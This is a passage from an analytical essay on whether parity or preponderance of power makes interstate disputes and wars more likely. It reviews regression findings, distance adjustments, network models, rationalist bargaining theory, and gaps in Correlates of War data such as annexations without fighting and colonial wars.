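| Three unusual pairs | −0.049 | 0.156 | 0.98 |
| Small island states | −0.078 | 0.151 | 0.97 |
| Region and shared entry year | −0.269 | 0.153 | 0.90 |
| Share at entry | −0.668 | 0.229 | 0.76 |
| Share at entry and rivalry | −0.358 | 0.237 | 0.86 |

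Even without extra controls, the effect is small and only just significant. Accounting for three pairs out of more than 21,000 removes five-sixths of it. The odds of a dispute in these pairs were almost six times what the rest of the model would predict. A general law about pairs of states should not depend on three of them. Setting aside hundreds of pairs because they fight a lot would be open to objection, since that could make any cause of fighting seem to disappear.

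The control for small islands is easier to defend. Tonga is much weaker than almost every other state and has had very few disputes, but it is also surrounded by ocean. Pairs that include a small island state have about 97 percent lower odds of a dispute than otherwise similar pairs, and nearly all of these pairs are very unequal in power. Without the control, they make preponderance look more peaceful than it is among states with some reason to quarrel.

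The control for region and entry year is the most direct test of Gibler's explanation, but it changes the coefficient least, from −0.304 to −0.269. The coefficient is no longer significant because the first estimate had barely passed the threshold. Most of the effect remains, so these figures support a narrower conclusion than Gibler's, namely that the link between parity and disputes is weak and depends heavily on a few unusual states.

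The regressions also don't rule out a small effect. With the three pairs accounted for, the margin of error still includes the original −0.304. It runs from about 14 percent fewer disputes at a power ratio of ten to one than at parity to about 11 percent more. Any effect in this range would be small compared with the effect of sharing a border.

Gibler got similar results when he divided the weaker state's score by the stronger state's. The coefficient fell from 0.148 to 0.023 once he accounted for the three pairs, and to −0.011 once he accounted for islands.

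He also checked whether parity was more dangerous before the Second World War, when a larger proportion of wars were between similar states. The basic coefficient for 1816 to 1939 was 0.066 with a standard error of 0.259, so there was no sign of a relation with disputes.

Gibler also ran a check relevant to power transition theory, which holds that parity is dangerous mainly when a state dislikes the existing order. He measured satisfaction by how closely a state's alliances matched those of the leading power (Britain before 1945 and the United States afterwards), on a scale from −1 to 1, and used the score of the less satisfied state in each pair. In the model that accounts for the three unusual pairs, a ten-to-one advantage multiplied the odds of a dispute by 0.80 when that score was 1, but by 1.87 when it was 0. Preponderance was therefore more dangerous than parity for less satisfied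 pairs, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Gibler considers the overall effect minimal, and it disappears when he controls for rivalry. Most of these pairs also never contended for leadership, and alliances are a poor measure of satisfaction.

### Whether rivalry causes parity or parity causes rivalry

The result for the share at entry fits Gibler's argument least well. When he holds a pair's share at entry constant, the coefficient on its current share more than doubles, to −0.668, and becomes clearly significant. Pairs that have become more equal since they entered the system have more disputes. A separate analysis of the change in share, using capabilities without the distance adjustment, gives a coefficient of −1.250, which means that the odds of a dispute rise by about 13 percent if the stronger side's share falls from 0.80 to 0.70.

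The apparent support for the idea that catching up is dangerous weakens when Gibler adds a variable for whether the two states are rivals. The coefficient on the change shrinks to −0.379 and is no longer significant, while rivals have more than seven times the odds of a dispute. Gibler concludes that hostility drives the move towards parity. A government that fears a stronger rival builds up its army and extracts more from its economy, which closes the gap between them. On this account, rivalry causes both the disputes and the growing equality.

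One objection to controlling for rivalry is that rivalry may itself result from parity. A weak state may wait to demand back a lost province until it has caught up with the state that holds it, and the demand then makes the two states rivals. In that case, controlling for rivalry removes the process by which parity leads to conflict.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 pairs of states moving towards parity are rivals, compared with 50 of 1,000 pairs whose power ratio stays the same. Suppose also that rivals have a 10 percent chance of a dispute each year and other pairs have a 1 percent chance.

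| | Disputes a year among rivals | Disputes a year among others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs moving towards parity | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| 1,000 pairs with a stable ratio | 5 | 9.5 | 14.5 |

The pairs moving towards parity have nearly twice as many disputes. But the difference vanishes if a researcher compares rivals only with rivals and other pairs only with other pairs, because each group has the same rate of disputes whether or not the pairs' power ratios are changing. Catching up could have created the extra 150 rivalries, or those rivalries could have come first and led the weaker states to arm. The numbers would be the same either way, and so would the results of a regression that controls for rivalry, so Gibler's result fits his explanation without ruling out the other one.

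Gibler has two better arguments for his reading. If capabilities are largely static, most pairs near parity have been there since they entered the system, before they had time to become rivals. And controlling for unusual pairs and small islands weakens the link between parity and disputes even without a control for rivalry. Neither argument fully settles the question for pairs whose ratio did change. A researcher would have to establish whether the gap in those pairs began to close before or after the first serious quarrel. Measuring the change in population or economic output alone would also help, since a government can enlarge its army within a year or two in response to a rival but cannot enlarge its population that quickly.

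In the data from before 1940, the coefficient on the stronger side's share rises from close to zero in the basic model to 1.395 in models that also control for rivalry. The higher figure would mean that a ten-to-one advantage raises the odds of a dispute by about 77 percent relative to parity. A coefficient that changes this much when researchers add controls is a weak basis for claims about either parity or preponderance.

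Gibler's regressions explain when disputes begin but don't cover whether they become wars. Geller studied only pairs of enduring rivals and found that disputes at parity were about twice as likely to be associated with war, so differences between rivals and other pairs cannot explain the result. The case that parity makes a dispute more likely to become a war is therefore stronger than the case that parity produces disputes.

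### Distance

An army is strongest near its own bases. As it moves away, it has to guard longer supply lines and leave troops behind, and fewer of its aircraft can reach the fighting. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Boulding called this decline the loss-of-strength gradient. The capability ratio between two states therefore depends on where they would fight.

The two invented states, Arland and Bessia, have CINC scores of 0.050 and 0.010. Suppose their capitals are 2,000 kilometres apart and each state loses half its strength for every 1,000 kilometres its forces travel.

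| Where they fight | Arland's strength | Bessia's strength | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arland's capital | 0.0500 | 0.0025 | 20 to 1 |
| Halfway | 0.0250 | 0.0050 | 5 to 1 |
| Bessia's capital | 0.0125 | 0.0100 | 1.25 to 1 |

A researcher who used only the scores at home would record this pair as five to one wherever the two states quarrelled. Yet Bessia has little chance of winning a war near Arland and a fair chance of defending its own capital. If Organski and Blainey are right about parity, Bessia should give way in disputes near Arland and fight in those near home.

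The opposite mistake is also possible. If both states had a score of 0.010, the usual measure would put them at parity, but at either capital the defender would be four times as strong as the attacker. Neither state could expect to conquer the other. If they stayed at peace, the pair would count as evidence against the claim that parity makes war more likely, even though the two would be far from equal wherever one attacked.

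Distance also reduces conflict more simply, because states that are far apart have less to quarrel about. In the directed model from *The Balance of Power and War*, doubling the distance between two states reduces the odds that one starts a confrontation with the other by about 12 percent, even after allowing for shared borders. A control for distance accounts for this effect but does not correct the capability ratio. To do that, a researcher has to discount each state's strength for distance before calculating the ratio.

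*Power, Parity, and Place*, published online in August 2025, argues that scholars have missed how relative power affects disputes because they forgot that power declines with distance. This is plausible, since misclassifying pairs of states by relative strength would tend to hide a real effect. But Gibler had already discounted capabilities for distance, using methods developed by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Douglas Lemke, and the results were consistent with those from the unadjusted measure. The estimate of −0.304 that fell nearly to zero with a control for three pairs already included this adjustment.

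Gibler's adjustment may still be too coarse, because it gives each pair one ratio based on the distance between the two states. Argentina and Britain are over 11,000 kilometres apart, but in 1982 they fought over islands about 500 kilometres from the Argentine coast. Britain's strength there depended on the ships it could send, and Argentina's on how long its aircraft could stay over the islands. To test the gradient properly, researchers need to know where each dispute took place. They also need to know where the peaceful pairs would have fought, which is much harder to find out.

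### Who starts a confrontation

*The Balance of Power and War* reports that stronger states start more confrontations, but that pairs of states with very unequal power have fewer of them. The two results are compatible, and the directed model could not have detected the second because of its algebraic form.

Leaving out the controls, the equation is

ln(odds that i starts a confrontation with j) = a + 0.0843 × ln(Cᵢ / Cⱼ)

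where the C's are the two states' CINC scores. At ten to one, the logarithm is 2.3 for the stronger state and −2.3 for the weaker one. The stronger state's odds are therefore 1.21 times what they would be at parity, and the weaker state's are 0.82 times. Suppose that at parity each side starts 10 confrontations in 10,000 dyad-years. At ten to one, the model predicts about 12.1 by the stronger side and 8.2 by the weaker, a total of 20.4 instead of 20.

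The total hardly changes because whatever the equation adds to one side, it takes from the other. Any coefficient of this size would give the same result. The directed model estimates what share of the confrontations each side starts, and it assumes that relative strength has almost no effect on the total number. The undirected model estimates that total without regard to which side started each confrontation.

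A single equation can include both effects if it has a separate term for inequality:

ln(odds that i starts a confrontation with j) = a + 0.0843 × ln(Cᵢ / Cⱼ) − c × |ln(Cᵢ / Cⱼ)|

Because of the bars, the last term is the same whichever state is stronger. If c were 0.15, the stronger side would start 8.6 confrontations at ten to one and the weaker side 5.8. The total would be 14.4, well below the 20 at parity, and the stronger side would still start 60 percent of them. Both sides would be less likely to start a confrontation than at parity, but the drop would be larger for the weaker side.

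The result about who starts confrontations is also less vulnerable to the objections of Hegre and Gibler. The two states in a pair share the same combined size, distance and history of rivalry, so these factors cannot explain why one starts more confrontations than the other. They could explain why some pairs have more confrontations than others, which is the subject of the undirected result. Balance-of-power theorists therefore have fairly solid evidence that the stronger side is more often the aggressor. The difference is modest, though, since a state with ten times its partner's capability is only about one and a half times as likely to start a confrontation.

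### Pairs that affect each other

All these regressions treat pairs as independent of one another, apart from the variables in the model. Cranmer and Desmarais (2015), in *A Critique of Dyadic Design*, use 1939 to illustrate the problem. Germany invaded Poland, and Britain went to war with Germany, giving the invasion as its main reason. A study of pairs treats these as two unrelated wars that began in the same week. If each had a probability of 1 in 1,000 that year, assuming independence would put the chance of both at 1 in a million, even though the first war made the second very likely.

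Cranmer and Desmarais accept pair-by-pair regressions if the pairs do not influence each other, or if the researcher has no interest in such influence and it is unrelated to the variables in the model. In the second case, the estimated effects remain sound and the researcher can correct the margins of error. Cranmer and Desmarais think researchers rarely have grounds to assume either condition.

The second condition is doubtful for relative power because coalitions create many unequal pairs. Ethiopia and China count as having fought each other in the Korean War because Ethiopia sent a battalion to the American-led force, a decision that had nothing to do with their relative strength. According to Cranmer and Desmarais, splitting the two world wars into pairs of states produces more than 500 wars, over half of the twentieth-century total counted this way. Every small state that joined a coalition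 against a great power adds a war at preponderance, which could make preponderance look more dangerous than it is.

Alliances can have the opposite effect on peaceful pairs. A strong state may leave a weak neighbour alone because the neighbour has a powerful protector. A researcher who compares only the two states may credit the peace to preponderance, when it depended on the protector making any contest much more even.

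*A mixed effects model for longitudinal relational and network data* (2010) relaxes the assumption of independence by adding two terms for each state to a regression of militarized disputes. One term is for how often the state starts disputes and the other for how often it is the target, beyond what its other characteristics would predict, and both can change over time. States that started more disputes than expected also tended to be targets more often, with a correlation of about 0.56. Distance still made disputes less likely. The United States had far more disputes than expected given its distance from the Middle East, and in 1991 Iraq and Jordan also stood out as frequent initiators.

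Terms like these would help with Hegre's objection. If a powerful state starts disputes with everyone, these terms capture that tendency as a trait of the state, rather than as separate evidence about each of its lopsided pairs. The remaining estimate is closer to the effect of relative power.

Other models go further and estimate the probability of the whole pattern of conflicts in a given year. In a common version,

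P(pattern) ∝ exp(β₁ × characteristics of the pairs in conflict + β₂ × shared enemies + β₃ × triangles)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". "Shared enemies" is the number of times that two states are both in conflict with a third, and "triangles" is the number of times that all three are in conflict with one another. In earlier work, Cranmer and Desmarais found that triangles are rare, because two states fighting the same enemy seldom fight each other as well.

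*Triangulating War* (Campbell, Cranmer and Desmarais, 2018) re-examines the finding that democracies rarely fight each other, which many scholars regard as close to a law of international politics. It argues that two democracies often have a dispute with the same autocracy, and that fighting each other as well would divide their forces and help their common enemy. After accounting for shared enemies, the paper finds no statistical support for the democratic peace, and pairs of democracies even appear more prone to conflict than mixed pairs.

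This result has the same weakness as Gibler's control for rivalry. Democracies may share enemies partly because they are democracies with similar interests. Shared enemies would then be one way democracy keeps them at peace, and controlling for shared enemies would hide a real effect. Still, if a finding this well established can depend on treating pairs of states as independent, the much weaker finding about parity could too.

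The correction could make parity look either more or less dangerous. If a great power is in conflict with five small neighbours of about equal strength, and the neighbours stay at peace with one another because they have a common enemy, the data will contain five lopsided pairs in conflict and ten even pairs at peace. A researcher using an ordinary regression would count this as strong evidence that parity keeps the peace. With a network model, the researcher could attribute the ten peaceful pairs to the common enemy, and parity might then look more dangerous than before.

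## Why the balance of capability might affect war

Regressions can show that evenly matched pairs of states go to war more often than unequal pairs, but not why. War harms both sides, so they would usually do better to agree beforehand to the outcome that fighting would have produced. Anyone who thinks that relative power affects war has to explain what stops states from reaching such an agreement. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) treats this as the central puzzle about war and analyses it with a simple bargaining model.

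### The bargaining range

Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a province. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and B wins all of it with probability 1 − p. The war costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, in the same units as the prize. On average, fighting is therefore worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B.

A prefers any share above p − cA to war. B would rather let A have any share below p + cB than fight, because B then keeps more than it could expect from a war. Both sides therefore prefer peace if A's share lies between

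p − cA and p + cB

These settlements make up the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war, so a range exists whenever war costs anything. In Fearon's example, two people have to divide $100, but each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

In the next table, each side's cost is 0.05 and p is A's share of the pair's total strength. Setting p this way is a simplification, because capability shares predict the outcomes of real disputes poorly.

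| A's strength relative to B's | p | Settlements both prefer to war (A's share) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.450 to 0.550 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.909 | 0.859 to 0.959 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.990 | 0.940 to 1 |

As p, A's chance of winning, rises, the range of deals shifts in A's favour, but there is always a deal that both sides prefer to war. *An Experimental Analysis of Asymmetric Power in Conflict Bargaining* (Sieberg, Clark and colleagues, 2013) describes this as the standard prediction of game theory, in which the stronger side pushes its demands to the limit and no conflict follows, however unequal the two sides are. At 100 to 1, B would even hand over the whole province, because a 1 percent chance of keeping it is worth less than the cost of fighting for it.

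The model measures the costs of war relative to the value of the prize. A government that cares intensely about the province therefore has a low cost of war, even if it expects heavy losses, and this low cost narrows the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. The range also narrows if soldiers and citizens suffer the harms of war but the leaders who decide on it do not. Fearon sets this possibility aside but considers it very important in practice.

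The model also assumes that the two sides can divide the prize. The immediate dispute before the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and only one candidate could hold it at a time. But Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible, because governments can pay each other or trade concessions on other issues. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Fearon thinks such deals usually fail because of domestic politics.

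### Disagreement about relative strength

Blainey's argument that wars begin when governments disagree about their relative strength fits this model. If A's estimate of p is higher than B's, the range shrinks, and it vanishes once the two estimates differ by more than cA + cB, which is 0.10 if each side's costs are 0.05.

Suppose B believes itself to be twice as strong as A thinks it is. The effect of this misjudgment depends on how unequal the two states are:

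| Ratio as A sees it | A's estimate of p | B's estimate of p | Difference | Least A will accept | Most B will give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.450 | 0.383 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.150 | 0.700 | 0.650 |
| 5 to 1 | 0.833 | 0.714 | 0.119 | 0.783 | 0.764 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.909 | 0.833 | 0.076 | 0.859 | 0.883 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 0.940 | Everything |

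At parity, A insists on at least 0.450 and B offers at most 0.383, so no settlement satisfies both. At 100 to 1, B still thinks it is twice as strong as A believes, but this raises its estimated chance of winning only from about 1 percent to 2 percent, so it concedes. A one percent error about relative strength changes p by about 0.0025 at parity but by only 0.0001 at 100 to 1.

The range reappears at about 6.7 to one, not far from Weede's threshold of ten to one, but the exact figure depends on the invented numbers. If each side's cost were 0.025 instead of 0.05, the range would reappear only at about 17 to one.

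*Information, Power, and War* (Reed 2003) reaches a similar conclusion from an ultimatum game, in which one state makes a demand and the other either accepts it or fights. Its formal analysis and statistical tests indicate that governments are most uncertain about each other near parity, which makes militarized conflict more likely there. But no dataset records what past governments believed about each other's strength, so a link between parity and conflict is only indirect evidence for this explanation. The same link would appear if, as Gibler argues, new neighbours tend to be both similar in power and prone to conflict.

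The example also assumes that losses from war are the same at every ratio. A state with a hundredfold advantage may expect to lose almost nothing, and a government fighting for its survival may be willing to bear almost any loss. If total losses at 100 to 1 were 0.008 of the prize instead of 0.10, a difference of 0.010 between the estimates would eliminate the bargaining range. Preponderance preserves peace in this model only if losses from war remain large, relative to the prize, for at least one side.

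It is also unclear why the two governments would go on disagreeing. Fearon argues that two rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate of each side's chance of winning, so a disagreement must come from poor reasoning or private information. Blainey mostly blamed poor reasoning, such as patriotic moods that distort military judgment. If the cause is private information, the two sides could in principle share it and avoid the war. But a weak state gains by pretending to be strong, so its opponent has reason to doubt what it says.

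Lindsey (2015) objects in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that governments have often found easy ways to prove their strength. In 1887, during difficult negotiations with Russia, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador a copy of Germany's secret treaty with Austria, and Russia accepted his terms. This weakens the argument that states can't communicate their capabilities, at least for facts that a government can safely reveal. A plan for a surprise attack, however, loses most of its value once the enemy has seen it.

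### How much the stronger side demands

Two governments can agree on p and still go to war because one misjudges how much the other minds the costs. Suppose A is at least as strong as B and makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand. A's cost of war is 0.05, and A knows only that B's cost is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 0.2.

If A demands p + d, B fights when its cost is below d, which has a probability of d / 0.2. A's expected payoff is

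(1 − d / 0.2)(p + d) + (d / 0.2)(p − 0.05) = p + 0.75d − 5d²

The best choice of d is 0.075, whatever p is. A therefore accepts a 37.5 percent risk of war both at parity and at ten to one. When p rises by 0.1, A demands 0.1 more and B is willing to concede 0.1 more. These opposing effects, which Powell identified in the debate between the two schools, cancel out here. Powell notes that Fearon had already found, in a 1992 conference paper, that the risk of war does not depend on p.

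The cancellation stops once A demands the whole province. A cannot ask for more than that, so d cannot exceed 1 − p.

| A's strength relative to B's | A's demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.575 | 37.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 0.984 | 37.5% |
| 20 to 1 | 1 | 24% |
| 100 to 1 | 1 | 5% |

The risk of war stays flat until about 12 to 1 and then falls, because B's chance of winning becomes too small to justify fighting even for the whole province. The pattern resembles the one Weede proposed, although the levels of risk are unrealistically high and real negotiations allow more than one offer. At 100 to 1, war is rare, but B gives up the whole province 95 percent of the time.

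### Why uncertainty may restrain governments

At parity, the outcome of a war is hard to predict even if both governments agree on the odds. Some theorists think this uncertainty makes governments cautious. In *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, Bas and Schub (2016) built a measure of uncertainty about war outcomes for systems with any number of states, and found that greater uncertainty makes war less likely, the opposite of what the argument about miscalculation suggests.

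The bargaining model can produce this result if governments dislike risk. Suppose each side values a share x of the province at √x, so that a guaranteed half is worth 0.71 instead of 0.5. At parity, A would accept as little as 0.20 of the province to avoid war. Even if B believed it was twice as strong as A thinks it is, it would let A have up to 0.62. Both sides would accept any settlement between these shares, although the same disagreement ruled out any deal when they were indifferent to risk.

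Bas and Schub's finding undermines the step from "parity makes the outcome uncertain" to "parity makes war likely". Whether uncertainty is dangerous depends on whether governments respond to it with caution or each assume the best. The finding does not show directly that parity keeps the peace, because Bas and Schub regard the capability ratio as an imprecise and theoretically inappropriate indicator of uncertainty. For example, two equal states may face a predictable war if a powerful neighbour is sure to join one of them.

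In *Are You Certain?*, Schub adds that certainty keeps the peace only when the available information justifies it. Leaders and their advisers often treat their estimates as more precise than they are. Schub argues that this happens most when leaders have no combat experience or exclude diplomatic officials from making the estimates. In those cases, greater certainty can make war more likely. Even a very strong state could therefore blunder into war if its leaders are sure the other side will give way.

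### Power and the existing division of benefits

The examples so far leave out who holds the province before the dispute begins. Powell argues that this matters more than whether the two states are equally powerful, because a government has reason to threaten war only if it expects fighting to leave it with more than it already has.

Let q be A's current share. A prefers war to the status quo if p − cA is greater than q, and B prefers war if p + cB is less than q. With costs of 0.05 on each side, the four simplest cases are as follows:

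| | A holds half | A holds nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are equal | Neither would rather fight | B would rather fight |
| A is ten times as strong | A would rather fight | Neither would rather fight |

Parity is safe if the two sides already share the province equally, and a ten-to-one advantage is safe if the stronger side already holds nearly all of it. At most one side can be dissatisfied at a time, because A is dissatisfied only if its chance of winning a war, p, is well above its share of the province, q, and B only if p is well below q.

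In Powell's model, a satisfied state with complete information would concede enough to a dissatisfied one to avoid a war, so dissatisfaction alone isn't enough to cause one. Powell therefore assumes that neither state knows how willing the other is to fight. The two take turns making offers until one side accepts or attacks. The probability of war is zero when the distribution of benefits roughly matches the distribution of power, and it generally rises as the mismatch grows.

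Powell's argument that war depends on the mismatch between states' power and their share of the benefits contradicts both schools. Parity would be most peaceful, as balance-of-power theorists claim, only if the states already divided the benefits evenly. Preponderance is not reliably peaceful either, because for any given division the mismatch can be largest when power is highly skewed. Powell suggests that this may explain why statistical studies have disagreed so much. A study of pairs in which the stronger states took what they wanted generations ago would find that preponderance is peaceful, while a study of pairs in which weak states still hold valuable territory would find the opposite.

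Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's bargaining model instead predicts that war is least likely when power is uneven, and that dissatisfaction with the status quo is unrelated to war. Powell, Fearon, and Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman derive three different answers from broadly similar games. They depend heavily on the models' assumptions, so choosing between the answers requires evidence.

Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2020), in *A Theory of Power Wars*, develop the idea of a mismatch further. They distinguish military power, which determines who would win a war, from political power, which determines who gets what in peacetime. In the simplest version of their model, the two sides cannot renegotiate, and the cost of war is a random number between 0 and 1 that both observe. The side with too little political power attacks if the cost is smaller than the gap between its two kinds of power:

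probability of war = military share − political share

A state with 70 percent of the military power and 50 percent of the political power would therefore go to war 20 percent of the time. Two militarily equal states would go to war 40 percent of the time if one held only a tenth of the political power. These figures assume that the cost of war averages half the value of the prize, so they illustrate the logic and do not estimate real risks. The mismatch between military and political power still matters when governments look ahead, and they may become more belligerent because the winner of a war also gains power for the next dispute. Herrera and colleagues report correlations in interstate war data that are consistent with the theory.

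In 2008, William Reed and three colleagues tested whether benefits change the effect of power. Carroll and Kenkel repeated the analysis with their DOE score and, contrary to the original conclusions, found that conflict was always most likely when the state with fewer benefits had a preponderance of power. This case is in the lower left cell of the table above, where A is ten times as strong but holds only half the province.

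The replication supports Powell's argument and counts against a general rule that preponderance is peaceful. But it is only one reanalysis, and "benefits" are as hard to measure across all pairs of states as satisfaction is in power transition theory. Territory is easier to observe. *Power, territory, and interstate conflict* (2017) reports that when the weaker state in a pair holds land the stronger one claims, the claimant becomes more likely to start a conflict as its power grows. Both results suggest that a strong state is most dangerous to a weak state that has something it wants.

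### Fast shifts in power

In Powell's 1996 model, relative power never changes. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains how, when it does change, two governments may fight even though each knows the other's strength and intentions perfectly.

Suppose the province yields 1 a year for the next ten years, and a war would decide who gets all of it. Fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.5 in total. A and B are equal today, but next year A's chance of winning will drop to 0.2.

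- If A fights now, it can expect 10 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 4.5.
- If A waits, B can offer it the whole yield of the first year, which is 1. After that, B could expect 9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 6.7 from a war over the remaining nine years, so it will leave A with at most 2.3. A's best possible total is 3.3.

A therefore attacks. Both sides would be better off if B promised to keep sharing the province equally, but they face a commitment problem because B will have every reason to break that promise once it is stronger, and nobody can force B to keep it.

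The speed of the change is crucial. If A's chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.2 over nine years instead of one, B could compensate A for each small loss as it happened, and A would have no reason to attack. When the change takes only one year, A attacks only if its chance of winning is about to fall below one third.

A state can face this problem while it is still far ahead. If A had a 90 percent chance of winning today, fighting now would be worth 8.5, and A would attack if it expected that chance to fall below 78 percent next year. At 78 percent, A would still be more than three times as strong as B. This supports Kim and Morrow's doubt that parity has a special effect during a power transition. Overtaking may be associated with war because it shows that power has been shifting, but the counts of overtaking do not distinguish fast shifts from slow ones.

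Powell finds the same mechanism in two other situations. When attacking first gives a large advantage, a state that waits can suddenly lose power. When the disputed territory is a source of strength, giving it up weakens a state in later negotiations, and Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the war of 1967. Powell also treats indivisible prizes as a commitment problem, because two states could in principle draw lots for a throne, but the loser might refuse to accept the result.

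Powell also explains war by the cost of staying armed. A state may prefer war to an indefinite peace if deterring its opponent year after year would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat once and for all. War can then occur even if neither side has misjudged anything.

Powell developed these arguments because explanations based on private information fit some wars badly. They imply that Britain would have satisfied Hitler in 1939 if it had known what he wanted. In fact, British leaders became more willing to fight as they learned more about his aims. Private information also poorly explains long wars, since both sides should know each other's strength after a few years of fighting. Only 13 of 78 interstate wars between 1816 and 1985 lasted three years or more, but these were among the most destructive.

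### When a state chooses to become stronger

In the example above, B grows stronger without deciding to. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, such as a weapons programme. In their account, if A can see the investment and attack before it makes B stronger, B has no reason to begin, so neither the shift in power nor the preventive war occurs.

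This changes if B can hide the investment. Suppose a secret programme costs B 0.5 and would reduce A's chance of winning to 0.2 after a year. If B does nothing, the two states keep sharing the province equally, and B gets 5 over ten years. If B starts the programme, it can expect only 4 if A discovers it and attacks, but about 7.2 if A doesn't notice. B therefore does better on average by starting the programme whenever the chance of discovery is below about 69 percent.

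A's suspicion can be just as dangerous. A expects 5 from an equal split if B has no programme, about 2.3 if B has one that A fails to stop, and 4.5 from attacking now. A therefore does better to attack if it believes there is at least a 19 percent chance that the programme exists. As Debs and Monteiro point out, a state may strike without conclusive evidence that its opponent is arming. The target may turn out to have no programme. In 2003, for example, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly over weapons programmes that Iraq had already ended.

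The ability to detect a rival's military investments is as important as the current balance. A large lead may not reassure the stronger state if the weaker one could secretly make an investment that would soon erase it. But reliable inspection could keep the peace even when the weaker state could catch up fast. The capability ratio doesn't measure how quickly the balance could shift or how likely the shift is to be detected.

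### How much anyone can predict

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, doubts that commitment problems explain many wars. If two states fight because one cannot promise to restrain itself later, it is unclear why they would ever stop fighting. Any settlement that ends the war must solve this problem, and if both sides could foresee that settlement, they could adopt it without fighting. If no such settlement exists, the war would have to continue until one side could no longer fight, and the prospect of such a destructive war should deter both.

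The objection has some merit for wars that end in compromise, but fighting can also make a previously impossible settlement possible. An attack that destroys a weapons programme or a rising state's industry prevents the expected shift in power. The weakened state may then have to concede more, but it no longer has a growing advantage that it cannot credibly promise to give up.

Gartzke considers uncertainty the main rational explanation for war. He argues that governments can take anything they both know, such as the size of their armies, into account when they bargain, so war must result from something that at least one of them does not know. Researchers usually know no more than the governments did, so they cannot identify it in advance either. Gartzke compares this to poker, which would be pointless if every player always held the same cards and everyone knew what they were.

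The uncertainty that leads some pairs of states to war must also exist in pairs that stay at peace. If it did not, governments could tell the two situations apart and adjust their offers. Gartzke therefore expects researchers to do little better than chance at predicting which crises become wars, though they may become good at identifying which states are likely to have a crisis. Even after a war, they could not explain why that crisis led to fighting when similar ones did not.

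Gartzke's argument does not rule out a difference in averages like the one Geller found among enduring rivals, even though the best forecast for any single dispute would still be peace. But it offers a reason why the capability ratio explains so little in most regressions. Both governments know roughly how strong each side is, so obvious differences in power mostly affect the terms on which they settle.

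## Surrenders, annexations and colonial wars that the tests leave out

If differences in power mostly affect the terms on which states settle, many of their effects will not appear in a list of wars. A dyad-year without a qualifying war counts as peaceful whether the two governments had no quarrel, the stronger one dropped its demand, or the weaker one signed away its independence.

A confrontation between very unequal sides can be missing from the interstate war list for several reasons. The weaker government may give in before any fighting, or the stronger army may occupy the country with too few deaths for COW to count a war. The weaker side may not qualify as a state.

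### Surrender under threat

Germany had already taken Czechoslovakia's fortified border regions without a war in autumn 1938, under the Munich agreement. German History in Documents and Images, an online archive, describes what followed in March 1939. Under pressure from Hitler, Slovak leaders declared independence on 14 March. Hitler then threatened to invade the rest of the country and bomb Prague unless President Emil Hácha gave in. Hácha signed a treaty that made the Czech lands a German protectorate and ordered the army not to resist the German troops who marched in on 15 March.

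COW lists no war between Germany and Czechoslovakia in 1939, because there was no sustained combat. The Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership List* (2024) counts a country as a member for the whole year if it belonged to the system at any time during that year. The year in which Germany abolished Czechoslovakia therefore enters the tests as a year of peace between them. The pair then disappears from the data until Czechoslovakia returns in 1945.

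Tests of militarized disputes are less vulnerable to this problem, since a threat to bomb a capital counts as a dispute. This may help explain why preponderance seems to reduce wars much more than it reduces disputes. If weak states often give way once threatened, they will have disputes nearly as often as other states, but those disputes will seldom become wars.

### Occupation with few deaths

In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union threatened Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania into signing treaties that let it station troops there, as Furlong recounts in *Denial*. In mid-June 1940 it sent all three governments ultimatums, which they accepted. According to Communist Crimes, a website on the history of communist rule, Soviet emissaries then installed puppet governments in Lithuania on 17 June, Latvia on 20 June and Estonia on 21 June. In the elections of 14 and 15 July, pro-Soviet candidates received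 over 90 percent of the vote, and Moscow knew the results twelve hours before voting ended. The Soviet Union annexed the three countries in August.

None of this appears on the interstate war list. Neither does Italy's invasion of Albania in April 1939, although some Albanian troops fought the landing. Too few people died to reach the threshold of 1,000, and COW ends Albania's membership in the state system on 7 April, the day the Italians landed.

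Another COW rule removes small states from the data especially quickly. When an enemy overruns a country, its government remains a member of the system only if it keeps an independent force of at least 100,000 in combat. Belgium and Serbia met this condition in the First World War, but the Dutch and Polish forces in exile did not in the Second. Estonia, with little more than a million people, could hardly have met it even if its government had escaped and fought on.

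### Opponents that COW does not count as states

When French forces began to conquer northern Vietnam in April 1882, the country had an emperor, an army and millions of inhabitants. But it did not have the British and French diplomatic missions that COW requires of a state, so the interstate data do not include it as France's opponent.

COW puts such conflicts on a separate list of extra-state wars, in which a state fights outside its own borders against an opponent that is not a recognised state. Sarkees dates the Third Franco-Vietnamese War from 25 April 1882 to 14 June 1884. From the following day, COW counts the conflict as an interstate war between France and China, because it judges that China had taken over most of the fighting against France. A test of parity therefore includes France against China, two large states, but omits France against Vietnam, which was far more lopsided and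 ended with Vietnam losing its independence.

The tests leave out both the wars of the nineteenth-century colonial empires and later conflicts such as India's five-day conquest of Hyderabad, a princely state surrounded by Indian territory, in September 1948.

### What the colonial wars would do to the war rates

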